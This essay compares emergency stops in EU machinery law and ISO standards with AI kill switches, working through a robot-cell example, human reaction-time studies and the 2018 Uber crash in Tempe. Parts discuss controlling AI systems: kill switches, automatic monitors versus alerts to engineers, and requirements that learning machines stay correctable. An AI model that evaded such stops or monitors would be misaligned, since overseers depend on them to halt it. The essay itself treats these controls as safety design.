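# Emergency stops as a backup to safer design, in machinery law and for AI kill switches

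## How machinery law ranks the emergency stop

An emergency stop is a control that a person operates to halt a machine's hazardous functions when danger is present or imminent. Most people know it as a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. On a long conveyor it may be a rope beside the belt, and on a machine that could trap both of an operator's hands it may be a pedal or a bar. European law requires most machines to have one, but bars manufacturers from fitting it in place of guards or other safeguards.

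An AI kill switch is any technical means people use to halt a running AI system, cut off its users or withdraw its computing power. People compare it with the emergency stop because both leave the decision to halt to a human, and because machine builders have already worked out, in law and technical standards, how far to rely on such a control.

*Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a machine as having at least one moving part. European machinery law also leaves information technology equipment to other legislation. These rules therefore place no obligations on a company that runs a chatbot in a data centre, and their reasoning can apply to it only by analogy.

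### Hazards, risks and safeguards

The main legal text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets the safety requirements that machinery must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service in the Union. Annex III contains the technical requirements and defines the key terms. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health, such as a moving blade or heavy arm. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A blade spinning inside a bolted steel casing is still a hazard, but it poses little risk until someone removes the casing.

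The casing is a guard, a part of the machine that protects people with a physical barrier. A protective device reduces the risk in another way, alone or together with a guard. A common example is the light curtain, which sends beams of light across an opening and signals the control system when a hand or body interrupts them.

Many of these safeguards work by stopping the machine. When a worker opens an interlocking guard, the interlock gives a stop command, and if the worker could reach the moving parts before they stop, a lock has to hold the guard shut until the danger has passed. This kind of stop, called a protective stop, requires no human decision, whereas an emergency stop begins with what the ISO draft calls "a single human action". The emergency stop ranks low because it relies on a person to notice the danger, not because stopping is a poor way to make machines safe.

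In ISO's breakdown of risk, the probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Removing the hazard makes all three irrelevant, and a fence reduces exposure. An emergency stop mostly improves the chance of escaping harm after something has already begun to go wrong. The designer has to consider whether the harm would arrive slowly, quickly or suddenly, because some hazards leave a person no time to notice the danger and press the button.

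### The order of priority

Section 1.1.2(b) of Annex III is the core of the European Union's scheme. It lists three principles that the manufacturer must apply "in the order given":

1. Eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks, through inherently safe design and construction.
2. Take the necessary protective measures against the risks that design cannot eliminate.
3. Inform users of the residual risks, meaning the risks that remain after those measures, and of any training or personal protective equipment they need.

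Inherently safe design means changing the machine itself rather than adding protection to it. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) gives examples such as replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn, leaving enough distance between moving and fixed parts that they cannot crush anyone, lowering the speed and power of moving parts, or putting maintenance points at ground level so that nobody has to climb. According to the Commission, a manufacturer must exhaust the possible design measures before resorting to protective measures, and must exhaust those before relying on warnings, taking into account the state of the art.

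The Commission wrote that guide for the older Machinery Directive, which applies until the new Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Both laws have the same three principles in the same order, and the same closing rule on emergency stops. The one relevant difference is that the Directive requires the manufacturer to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" by design, whereas the Regulation requires the manufacturer to eliminate the hazard and, only if that is impossible, to minimise the risk. The guide explains the Directive but is not legally binding.

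The Union has already amended the Regulation, which does not yet apply. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment exempts machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, which has its own order of risk-reduction measures. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. The recital explaining the amendment discusses only these AI requirements, not the order of priority or the emergency stop.

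The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object, in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that AI safety components in machinery will for a time have no AI-specific legal regime equivalent to the one they lost. EUROGIP points out that the general requirements of the Regulation still cover such machines. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the driver has to act as the backup and slam on the brakes, stopping only a few metres short.

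### "Not a substitute"

Section 1.2.4.3 requires machinery to have one or more emergency stop devices "to enable actual or impending danger to be averted", with two exceptions. The devices must be easy to identify, see and reach, and must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Once someone presses the button, the stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it may allow a restart but must not itself restart the machinery. Where several machines work together, a neighbouring provision requires the stop controls to be able to halt related equipment as well if its continued operation might be dangerous.

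Under European Union machinery law, an emergency stop must back up the other safeguards and is "not a substitute for them".

The emergency stop ranks as a backup because, as the European Commission writes in section 202 of its guide, it "does not itself provide protection". A guard protects a worker who is tired, distracted or looking the other way, but a stop button does nothing until someone notices the danger, understands it, and reaches and presses the button. The Commission describes the stop as a device for operators to use if a hazardous situation arises "despite the other protective measures taken", which assumes that other measures are in place.

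The Commission's reason is a little too strong if taken literally. The same passage acknowledges that an emergency stop can prevent a dangerous situation from becoming an accident, or at least make the accident less severe. In ordinary speech that counts as protection, and I would be surprised if the drafters meant to deny it.

A stronger argument is that the emergency stop works only if someone presses it. The button itself doesn't remove the hazard or reduce people's exposure to it. And if a manufacturer leaves out the guard because the machine has a button, the button is no longer a backup to anything.

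Other provisions also limit reliance on the operator. The European Union requires manufacturers to respect ergonomic principles that include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and a machine whose safety depends on an operator with a hand near the button demands such monitoring. Under the ISO draft, designers may not use training, experience or ability as a substitute for safe design or safeguarding wherever those are practicable.

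The emergency stop is still important. It must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it overrides whatever mode the operator has selected. But although it outranks nearly everything else in the control system, the order of priority for safety measures does not allow it to replace any guard. These two kinds of rank are easy to confuse. The rule that a command to halt must always override a command to continue settles conflicts between commands, but it does not imply that being able to halt the machine is enough to make it safe.

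### Where ISO 12100 places the stop

The Regulation contains the ban on substitution but does not assign the emergency stop to one of its three principles. That classification comes from ISO 12100, the basic standard on which the more specialised machine-safety standards rest. Such standards are voluntary, but they appeal to manufacturers because a machine that follows one formally cited by the Union is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

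ISO 12100 turns the order of priority into a three-step method: inherently safe design, then safeguarding together with complementary protective measures, then information for use. The emergency stop belongs to the second step as a complementary protective measure, which a designer adds to design and safeguarding. Other complementary measures include ways of freeing trapped people, means of disconnecting a machine from its power supply and releasing stored energy, and provisions for safe access.

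If two machine parts close on each other and could crush a hand, the designer first tries to make the gap either wide enough for a hand to enter safely or too narrow for a hand to enter. If the work rules out both, the designer adds a guard or a light curtain. The designer then adds an emergency stop in case someone still gets caught, and describes any remaining risk in the instructions. A designer who skipped to the emergency stop would leave the gap as dangerous as before and rely on a quick reaction from someone nearby or from the person whose hand is in it.

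An emergency stop is a complementary measure, and it ranks above a warning sign because information for use may not replace design, safeguarding or complementary measures. It ranks below a guard, even though both belong to the same step, because it may not replace safeguarding.

The ISO draft also gives an empirical reason for putting design first. Measures built into the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas experience has shown that even well-designed safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. According to the draft, people usually defeat a safeguard because it slows production, is awkward to use, or prevents a task, or because they don't see the point of it. The order is therefore based partly on a prediction of how people will behave around machines in use. Design is also the only step that can eliminate a hazard, since later steps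 only manage the hazards that remain.

The three-step method requires the designer to use up the options at each step before moving to the next. The order of the steps does not indicate how much risk each one removes in a given case, so a good emergency stop on one machine may well prevent more injuries than a poor guard on another.

ISO is revising the standard. The existing edition dates from 2010, and the second draft of its successor is dated 14 October 2025. The draft keeps the three steps and the place of the emergency stop, but it replaces the term "protective measure" with "risk reduction measure", so the stop becomes a complementary risk reduction measure. It also adds the unintended self-evolving behaviour of AI to the reasons a machine may malfunction. The draft says that designers should question whether an emergency stop is the best solution if the machine cannot halt its hazardous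 process quickly without creating additional hazards, or if the stop cannot reduce the risk.

### The wording since 1996

The emergency stop has its own standard, ISO 13850. The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), builds on a European standard of 1992 and already bans using the stop in place of other protection. Under clause 4.1.2, the function "shall not be applied for use as a substitute for safeguarding measures" or for other safety-critical functions. The clause also recommends designing the stop as a backup measure, for example in case of failure. The ban is a requirement, worded with "shall", while the backup role is a recommendation, worded with "should". A further clause forbids an emergency stop that impairs the effectiveness of protective devices.

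A second edition followed in 2006 and a third in 2015. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) states the purpose as averting emergencies that arise "from the behaviour of persons or from an unexpected hazardous event". Its published summary describes the function as complementary to other protective measures, in line with the vocabulary of ISO 12100, while the Regulation keeps the older word, backup. The change appears to be one of terminology, as neither word allows a stop button to take the place of a guard.

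Britain uses the same emergency-stop standard. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015) is the national version of ISO 13850, which the European standards body had adopted without modification. British guidance on guarding likewise favours measures that do not depend on someone doing the right thing. *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures*, from the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, ranks ways of protecting a worker who enters a machine to clear a blockage. Isolating the electrical supply and locking it off comes first. A system of exchanged keys comes second. With these, the machine cannot restart until the worker leaves and returns a key, so the person in danger controls the risk throughout. Interlocked gates, light curtains and fixed guards follow.

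HSE calls the lowest-ranked arrangements unacceptable. One is a padlocked gate that workers are supposed to open only after isolating the power, which HSE rejects because workers are unlikely to comply every time. Another is a system of work that relies on an operator and the control system to keep the machine still while someone is inside. That verdict depends on better safeguarding being reasonably practicable, which HSE says it is. HSE's table has no entry for emergency stops, but a stop button used as the only protection would depend on an operator and a control system in much the same way.

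### Machines with no emergency stop

The European Union does not require an emergency stop on portable hand-held or hand-guided machinery, or on any machine where it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the risk calls for. The European Commission gives the example of a machine that cannot stop much faster than it does under its normal stop control without becoming unstable or breaking up. The manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop on such a machine, provided that the normal stop control is clearly visible and quick to reach, even for people who do not know the machine.

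The order of priority has no comparable exemption. Under general principle 2 of Annex III, most of the technical requirements apply only to machines that present the hazard in question, but the principles in section 1.1.2 "apply in all cases". The manufacturer must therefore always attempt safe design, even though a machine may lawfully have no emergency stop. This is probably the most awkward feature of the law for anyone who wants to treat an AI kill switch as a main safety measure, because the stop is the part that can be left out.

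The exemption also contains a test that is easy to apply elsewhere. A manufacturer gets credit for an emergency stop only if it would halt the machine sooner, or allow some other necessary action, compared with what the machine already has. The law does not require a stop that fails this test, or count it as even a weak safety measure.

### Working with the guard open

Sometimes a guard has to come off. A technician setting up a machine may need to see and touch parts that the guard normally covers, and one might expect the law to fall back on the emergency stop at this point, with a colleague standing by the button. Section 1.2.5 takes another route. If a machine must be able to run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, the mode selector has to do four things at once:

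- disable all other control or operating modes;
- allow hazardous functions only through controls that require sustained action;
- allow those functions only in reduced risk conditions, while preventing hazards from linked sequences;
- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, whether on purpose or by accident.

A control that requires sustained action is called a hold-to-run control. The machine moves only while the operator keeps pressing, and halts if the operator lets go for any reason. An emergency stop has to be pressed to halt the machine, so the machine keeps running if the operator isn't paying attention. The "reduced risk conditions" are typically lower speed or movement in small increments, which the European Commission presents as compensation for the protection the technician has lost.

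If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other protective measures that keep the technician's work area safe. The Commission adds that instructions, warnings and training are not enough on their own. The emergency stop stays available, as in every mode, but the law does not count it as a replacement for the missing guard. The manufacturer has to slow the machine and let it move only with continuous human consent, even though relying on the button would be easiest to justify here, with the guard gone and a person watching closely.

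### Machines that learn, and the limits of the state of the art

The Regulation also covers machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", including machines that keep learning in use. For these machines, the European Union places much of the burden on the control system, which must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The control system must also prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to maintain its inherent safety. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

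These requirements also include a rule, for machinery in general, that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. The manufacturer has to satisfy both this rule and the limits on what the machine may do. Under the European Commission's interpretation of the three steps, designing a control system to function safely counts as inherently safe design, which means that limiting a learning machine's task belongs to the first step.

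The essential requirements are mandatory, but the state of the art may make it impossible to meet their objectives. In that case, general principle 3 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to design and build the machine, as far as possible, "with the purpose of approaching those objectives".

This provision could give a defender of AI kill switches their strongest argument. Suppose that no developer yet knows how to make a very capable AI system inherently safe. A developer who has honestly exhausted the possible design measures may then rely on later measures without breaking the order. HSE's proviso gives the argument some support, because it rules out reliance on an operator where better safeguarding is reasonably practicable, and sometimes it may not be.

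But this argument is limited, because a gap in the state of the art relaxes the objective only to the extent that the objective is out of reach. The manufacturer must still take whatever partial measures exist, such as lower power, a narrower task or a barrier that covers most of the danger zone, and must take more of them as the state of the art advances. Principle 3 also contains no exception to the rule on emergency stops. However little protection the other measures provide, the stop remains their backup, and the manufacturer has to disclose any shortfall as a residual risk.

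## A robot cell protected by a fence, a light curtain or a button

Suppose a robot arm moves parts from a conveyor into a press and needs 0.4 seconds to halt after a stop command. That figure is realistic. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses 0.4 seconds for a small arm, the UR3, based on its user manual. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives 0.43 seconds for another robot, plus 0.1 seconds to react to the command. Workers sometimes have to approach the arm to clear a jam or pick up a dropped part, and it could strike them or crush them against the press.

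Robots are harder to keep clear of than most machines. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, warns that a robot can move fast and powerfully through a large space beyond its base, and that some programmed movements may happen so rarely that nobody expects them. An arm that looks switched off may only be waiting for a signal from a press, and DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), guidance from the German accident insurers, lists waiting positions and unexpected start-up among the particular hazards of robots.

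The designer could choose a slower and weaker robot, a fence with an interlocked gate, a light curtain, or only an emergency stop. The law prohibits the last option, but comparing it with the others shows what an emergency stop lacks.

### A slower and weaker robot

The European Union puts inherently safe design first. For moving parts, the European Commission suggests limiting their force, or limiting their kinetic energy through their mass and speed. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm moving at half the speed carries a quarter of the energy. A slower arm also travels less far while stopping. In the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop, the arm could travel up to 800 mm at 2,000 mm/s and no more than 100 mm at 250 mm/s.

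The lower figure is the usual speed limit when a technician uses a hold-to-run control to set up or program a robot with the safeguards open. According to DGUV, the only hazard at that speed is generally being bumped by the robot.

A slow arm protects someone who has their back to it, but not from every hazard. OSHA points out that even a robot with a payload of only 3 kg can be used in very dangerous applications, and a light arm holding a blade will still cut at low speed. The factory may also need the arm to move faster to keep up with the press.

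A designer can reduce the space in which a robot arm can hit anyone. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* (Fryman, 2002) describes a US robot standard that requires the user to install devices that limit the arm's range, including a hard mechanical stop on the axis with the largest movement. These devices must work independently of the robot's program, so a programming error cannot send the arm past them.

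### A fence with an interlocked gate

If the job needs full speed, the designer surrounds the robot arm with fixed panels that workers can remove only with tools, and adds a gate for maintenance. An interlock stops the robot when the gate opens. If part of the interlock fails or is missing, the robot must also stop or be unable to start.

With a gate, the designer still has to allow for the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to stop. The gate must either be far enough away that nobody can reach the arm in that time after opening it, or stay locked until the arm is still. A lock protects the person outside however long the robot takes to stop.

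A colleague might close the gate and restart the robot while a worker is inside the cell. ISO therefore requires extra measures against an unexpected restart wherever a whole person can get in, and requires the designer to check whether someone inside could reach the reset control. A solid fence, unlike a light curtain, can also catch a part that flies out of the gripper.

### A light curtain and its distance

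An operator who loads parts every minute would soon tire of opening a gate, so the designer can leave that side of the cell open and put a light curtain across it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a light curtain around the robot's workspace as the usual industrial method of stopping a robot before a person can reach it.

The curtain has to stand far enough away for the arm to halt before the person arrives. The standard for working out that distance is ISO 13855, whose current edition, the third, dates from November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a supplier of safety equipment, gives the formula as:

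S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance between the curtain and the hazard zone, in millimetres. It may not be less than 100 mm.
- K is the approach speed: 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the sensor reacts until the danger is over. It covers the safety electronics, the machine's own stopping time and a tolerance. Anyone who measures it on a real machine takes the highest of ten readings.
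- DDS is the reaching distance, meaning how far part of the body can get past the curtain before the curtain reacts.
- Z is a supplement for the particular application, to cover matters such as measurement uncertainty or weakening brakes.

The distance is essentially approach speed times total stopping time, plus an allowance, as in the older formula, S = K × T + C. The new edition replaces the terms "minimum distance" and "intrusion distance" with "separation distance" and "reaching distance", and according to Pilz it makes the allowances more complex.

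For this robot, the designer first calculates the distance using the speed of a reaching hand, which gives 2,000 × 0.4 = 800 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the designer may use walking speed instead, provided the resulting distance is at least 500 mm. That gives 1,600 × 0.4 = 640 mm, plus the allowance.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses the older allowance of 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 30 mm object would need another 128 mm, or 768 mm in all. Designers should now take the allowance from the 2024 edition.

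The 640 mm distance is based on a total T of 0.4 seconds. If the curtain and controller added another 0.1 seconds, the distance would grow by 160 mm. A walking humanoid robot may also approach the curtain from the other side, and its speed then adds to the person's.

ISO describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but they don't cover someone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine. Even a light curtain positioned using these speeds may therefore not stop the machine before such a person reaches it.

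### An emergency stop alone

A line painted on the floor could replace the curtain. A colleague would stand near a red button and press it if anyone crossed the line while the robot was running. How far from the robot would the line have to be?

ISO 13855 does not list emergency stops among the safeguards it covers, so this use of the formula is only an illustration. If the colleague takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press the button, the total time is 1.9 seconds and the distance is 3,040 mm. If the colleague takes 5 seconds, the distance is 8,640 mm, which is more space than many workshops could spare around a single robot.

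Both human times are assumptions. Researchers have measured how quickly people stop robots in a slightly different situation, in which a robot moved unexpectedly and a person who knew this might happen pressed a button.

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) cites a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. Participants pressed a control to raise a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to press the stop. Adding two standard deviations, a common allowance for slower responses, gives 1.42 seconds.

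Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which nine men had to press a stop button when a robot arm overshot its target. The men took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 150 mm/s and about 0.25 seconds at 450 mm/s, probably because the faster overshoot was easier to see. The arm still travelled further at the higher speed, 109 mm compared with 60 mm.

In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993), people sat beside a small robot that started at random moments. Those watching it responded in 0.61 to 0.73 seconds, depending on how far away it was. Those who could only hear it took 0.9 to 1.1 seconds on average, excluding the 30 to 50 per cent of starts that got no response. In another trial, people read a book with one hand resting on the robot so they could feel it move. They still took 0.92 seconds when they had to move a hand to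 the button.

The table applies the formula to these times, assuming a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, a robot that stops in 0.4 seconds and no allowance.

| What triggers the stop | Time before the command | Total time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain (response included in the 0.4 s) | 0 s | 0.4 s | 640 mm |
| Fastest average in the pilot by Helander and colleagues | 0.25 s | 0.65 s | 1,040 mm |
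| Average in the Japanese experiment | 0.53 s | 0.93 s | 1,490 mm |
| Fukaya's readers, hand away from the button | 0.92 s | 1.32 s | 2,110 mm |
| Slower response in the Japanese experiment | 1.42 s | 1.82 s | 2,910 mm |
| Assumed bystander near the button | 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 3,040 mm |
| Assumed bystander far from the button | 5 s | 5.4 s | 8,640 mm |

The assumption of 1.5 seconds looks reasonable for an attentive colleague, though perhaps a little long. None of these experiments directly supports the 5 seconds, but someone who takes a second to react and then walks six metres to the button at 1.6 metres per second would need nearly that long.

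### What the button needs from people

Unlike the locked fence, the button works only if someone is watching, recognises the danger, can reach the control and acts in time.

Fukaya notes that people are bad at watching for a fault that may never come, and that some inspection lines mix in defective items to keep inspectors alert. The participants in the experiments knew that the robot would misbehave, usually within a minute or so. A worker beside a robot that has run properly for a year has no such warning, so the measured times are probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

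Recognition is a separate difficulty, since the program may contain odd-looking movements that are perfectly safe. Helander and colleagues model the choice with signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from background noise. An operator who stops a safe movement has raised a false alarm, and one who lets a dangerous movement continue has missed. The rarer the danger and the more costly a false alarm, the more evidence the operator will want before pressing. If management insists on keeping the line moving, operators may wait too long. The model adds together the two ways in which a person can fail:

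probability of injury = probability of a late response + probability of a wrong decision

A better button helps only with late responses. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested two button sizes in ten positions on a portable robot controller. On average, people took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds to move a hand to the button and press it, and they were quickest with a large button on the front. The best design would save about 0.06 seconds over the worst, in which time a person walks roughly 95 mm. Most of the delay in the other experiments must therefore have come from noticing the problem and deciding to act, and changing the button's shape would do little to shorten that.

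Hold-to-run controls stop the robot when the operator lets go, but according to Fryman, many people tighten their grip in an emergency instead. Designers responded with a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position, so the robot halts whether the person lets go or squeezes harder.

### Protective stop and emergency stop

The light curtain and the button both make the robot safe by halting it, and they may use the same brakes. ManualsLib's *Safety manual for robot* describes a controller whose protective stop and emergency stop can trigger the same categories of halt. If both triggered the same category, the arm would take the same 0.4 seconds to halt.

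The light curtain counts as safeguarding, while the button is only a complementary measure, because the curtain issues a stop command whenever something interrupts its beams, without anyone having to judge whether the interruption is dangerous.

Fryman makes the same distinction between an emergency stop, which an operator triggers after seeing a problem, and what the US standard calls a safety stop, which a safeguarding device may trigger by itself. He argues that the safety stop's circuit must be more reliable than the emergency stop's, because the person in danger may not know about the danger or that the sensor has failed, whereas someone who presses a button and sees the arm keep moving at least knows that something is wrong.

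Keeping the emergency stop separate from the automatic stop is practical, because an emergency stop halts everything and takes effort to reset. If every entry to the cell triggered it, workers would come to see it as an obstacle and try to defeat it. On Universal Robots' arms, the emergency stop cuts power to the motors after a controlled halt, while the automatic stop, called a safeguard stop, holds the arm still under power so that work can resume easily. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified both functions to the same level of reliability, so on these robots at least, better electronics don't explain why the automatic stop ranks higher.

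For an AI system, the same distinction would separate a monitor that suspends the system automatically from a switch that an engineer has to decide to use, even if both shut down the same computers. A monitor that only alerts the engineer would belong with the switch. It could help the engineer notice a problem sooner, but a person would still have to judge the alert and act on it.

### What the button can do that the others cannot

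The light curtain is fast, but it reacts only to the trigger specified in advance, an object crossing a plane. It will miss smoke from a motor, a gripper about to drop its load, or a worker already behind the beams when the arm starts to move. A person can notice all of these, including combinations that no designer considered, and can press the button without understanding the fault.

Designed protections sometimes fail. DGUV reports that accidents with robots and similar automatic machines in Germany trended downward between 2005 and 2012, while the number of installed robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000. But failed components and bypassed safeguards were among the causes of the accidents that still happened. In either case, a person may face a moving robot without the intended protection, and a stop button may be the only working safeguard left.

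The button can also help after an injury has begun. If a robot arm is slowly pressing a worker against a post, stopping it after two seconds could limit the injury to bruises instead of broken ribs. The European Commission advises putting emergency stops inside danger zones where people might become trapped. On some machines, the stop must also open the gap where the person is caught, or allow someone to open it.

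The weakness in this argument for the button is that people are likely to react most slowly to events that nobody foresaw. They have no training for them and may spend several seconds working out what they are seeing. But a slow response is still better than none, unless the harm is over before anyone can react.

An invented example shows why this supports the button as a backup and not as the main protection. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous events would each injure someone if nothing intervened, that fences and light curtains prevent 990 of those injuries, and that a button prevents half of the rest. The button then reduces the injuries from ten to five, whereas a button without the other safeguards would leave 500. It may well prevent fewer than half of the last ten, since those are the unusual cases, but preventing even two or three would justify such a cheap device.

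### Harm and the stopping delay

The separation distance is a special case of a more general calculation. The stopping delay is the time from the start of a dangerous event to the actual halt, and it is the sum of the time needed for detection, decision and execution. Ikeda and Suzuki (2015), in *Measurement of Overall Stopping Performance with Emergency Stop Operation Characteristics for Robots*, propose measuring the human action and the robot's stopping performance together for this reason, because both affect where the button should go. If the harm accumulates at a steady rate, then:

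harm before the halt = rate of harm × stopping delay

Suppose the robot sprays a toxic solvent, and a broken hose releases 50 millilitres per second. An automatic sensor stops the flow in 0.4 seconds, after 20 millilitres have escaped. With a button, the flow takes the same 0.4 seconds to stop after the press, so 95 millilitres escape if the colleague who needs 1.5 seconds presses it, and 270 if the one who needs 5 seconds does.

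The formula doesn't apply directly to a single blow from the arm, which has no steady rate. The outcome then depends on whether the arm stops before contact, and the separation distance gives it time to do so. If the leak gets worse as the hose tears, the later seconds do more damage than the earlier ones, so multiplying by the starting rate gives too low a figure.

A designer can reduce either the rate or the delay, and halving one has the same effect as halving the other. But the delay has a lower limit, because the machine itself takes 0.4 seconds to halt and a person adds to that. In a later experiment by Fukaya, even young people who were touching the robot and already holding the button took about 0.2 seconds on average. The rate can fall much further. If the factory can switch from the toxic solvent to water, a leak that runs for an hour will leave only water to clean up.

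## Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The car's brakes worked, but Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

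The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and software that did all the driving on routes mapped in advance. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

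Vasquez had much the same role as an emergency stop, since she could halt the car once she noticed something was wrong. She had also become the main protection, because Uber had switched off one automatic braking system and restricted the other. The comparison is only an analogy, because European machinery law doesn't govern a car in Arizona.

### The last six seconds

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
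|---|---|---|
| about 6 s | 71 km/h | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | New classification: unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | New classification: vehicle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
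| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | New classification: bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | New classification: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | New classification: bicycle, in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| about 1 s | – | Vasquez looks up |
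| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Vasquez starts to steer left, which switches off the automated driving |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her tracking history each time, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as she was.

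Uber knew that people cross roads in this way and trained its operators to expect it, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The company had therefore foreseen the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert her that the delay had begun. If the car could still avoid the collision within the braking limits after the delay, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

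The company was worried about false alarms, because a car that brakes violently for a hazard that isn't there is also dangerous. Its crash records suggest that the worry was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking.

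When the emergency began, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. It travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so immediate full braking might still have ended in a slow collision. The software was limited to about three quarters of that force, and it did not brake even that hard after the delay.

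The Volvo also came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. These switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

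Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. With no help from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 cases and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

Those results may be somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was simulating its own product, assumed ideal sensors, and rated the pedestrian function only up to 69 km/h, slightly below the car's speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by driving the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

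Volvo's warning alone might not have been enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but if she had taken as long to respond to Volvo's warning, she would have acted half a second after the impact. The warning, like the emergency stop button, depended on a person to act, whereas the automatic braking, like the robot cell's protective stop, did not.

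### Watching a system that seldom fails

Automation complacency is the decline in attention when people watch a system that seldom fails. The NTSB found it in studies of simulated industrial plant and air traffic control, in aviation crashes, and in the grounding of a passenger ship. Citing Davies and Parasuraman (1982), the NTSB reports that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making a system more reliable therefore tends to make the person watching it more likely to miss a failure when one occurs.

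Vasquez had ample opportunity to become complacent. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. A test car had struck something in only two of the company's 37 recorded crashes and incidents, and in one of those the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

Footage from the inward-facing camera shows that she spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her longest glance came on the same stretch of road during the first lap and lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 72 km/h to travel about 530 metres.

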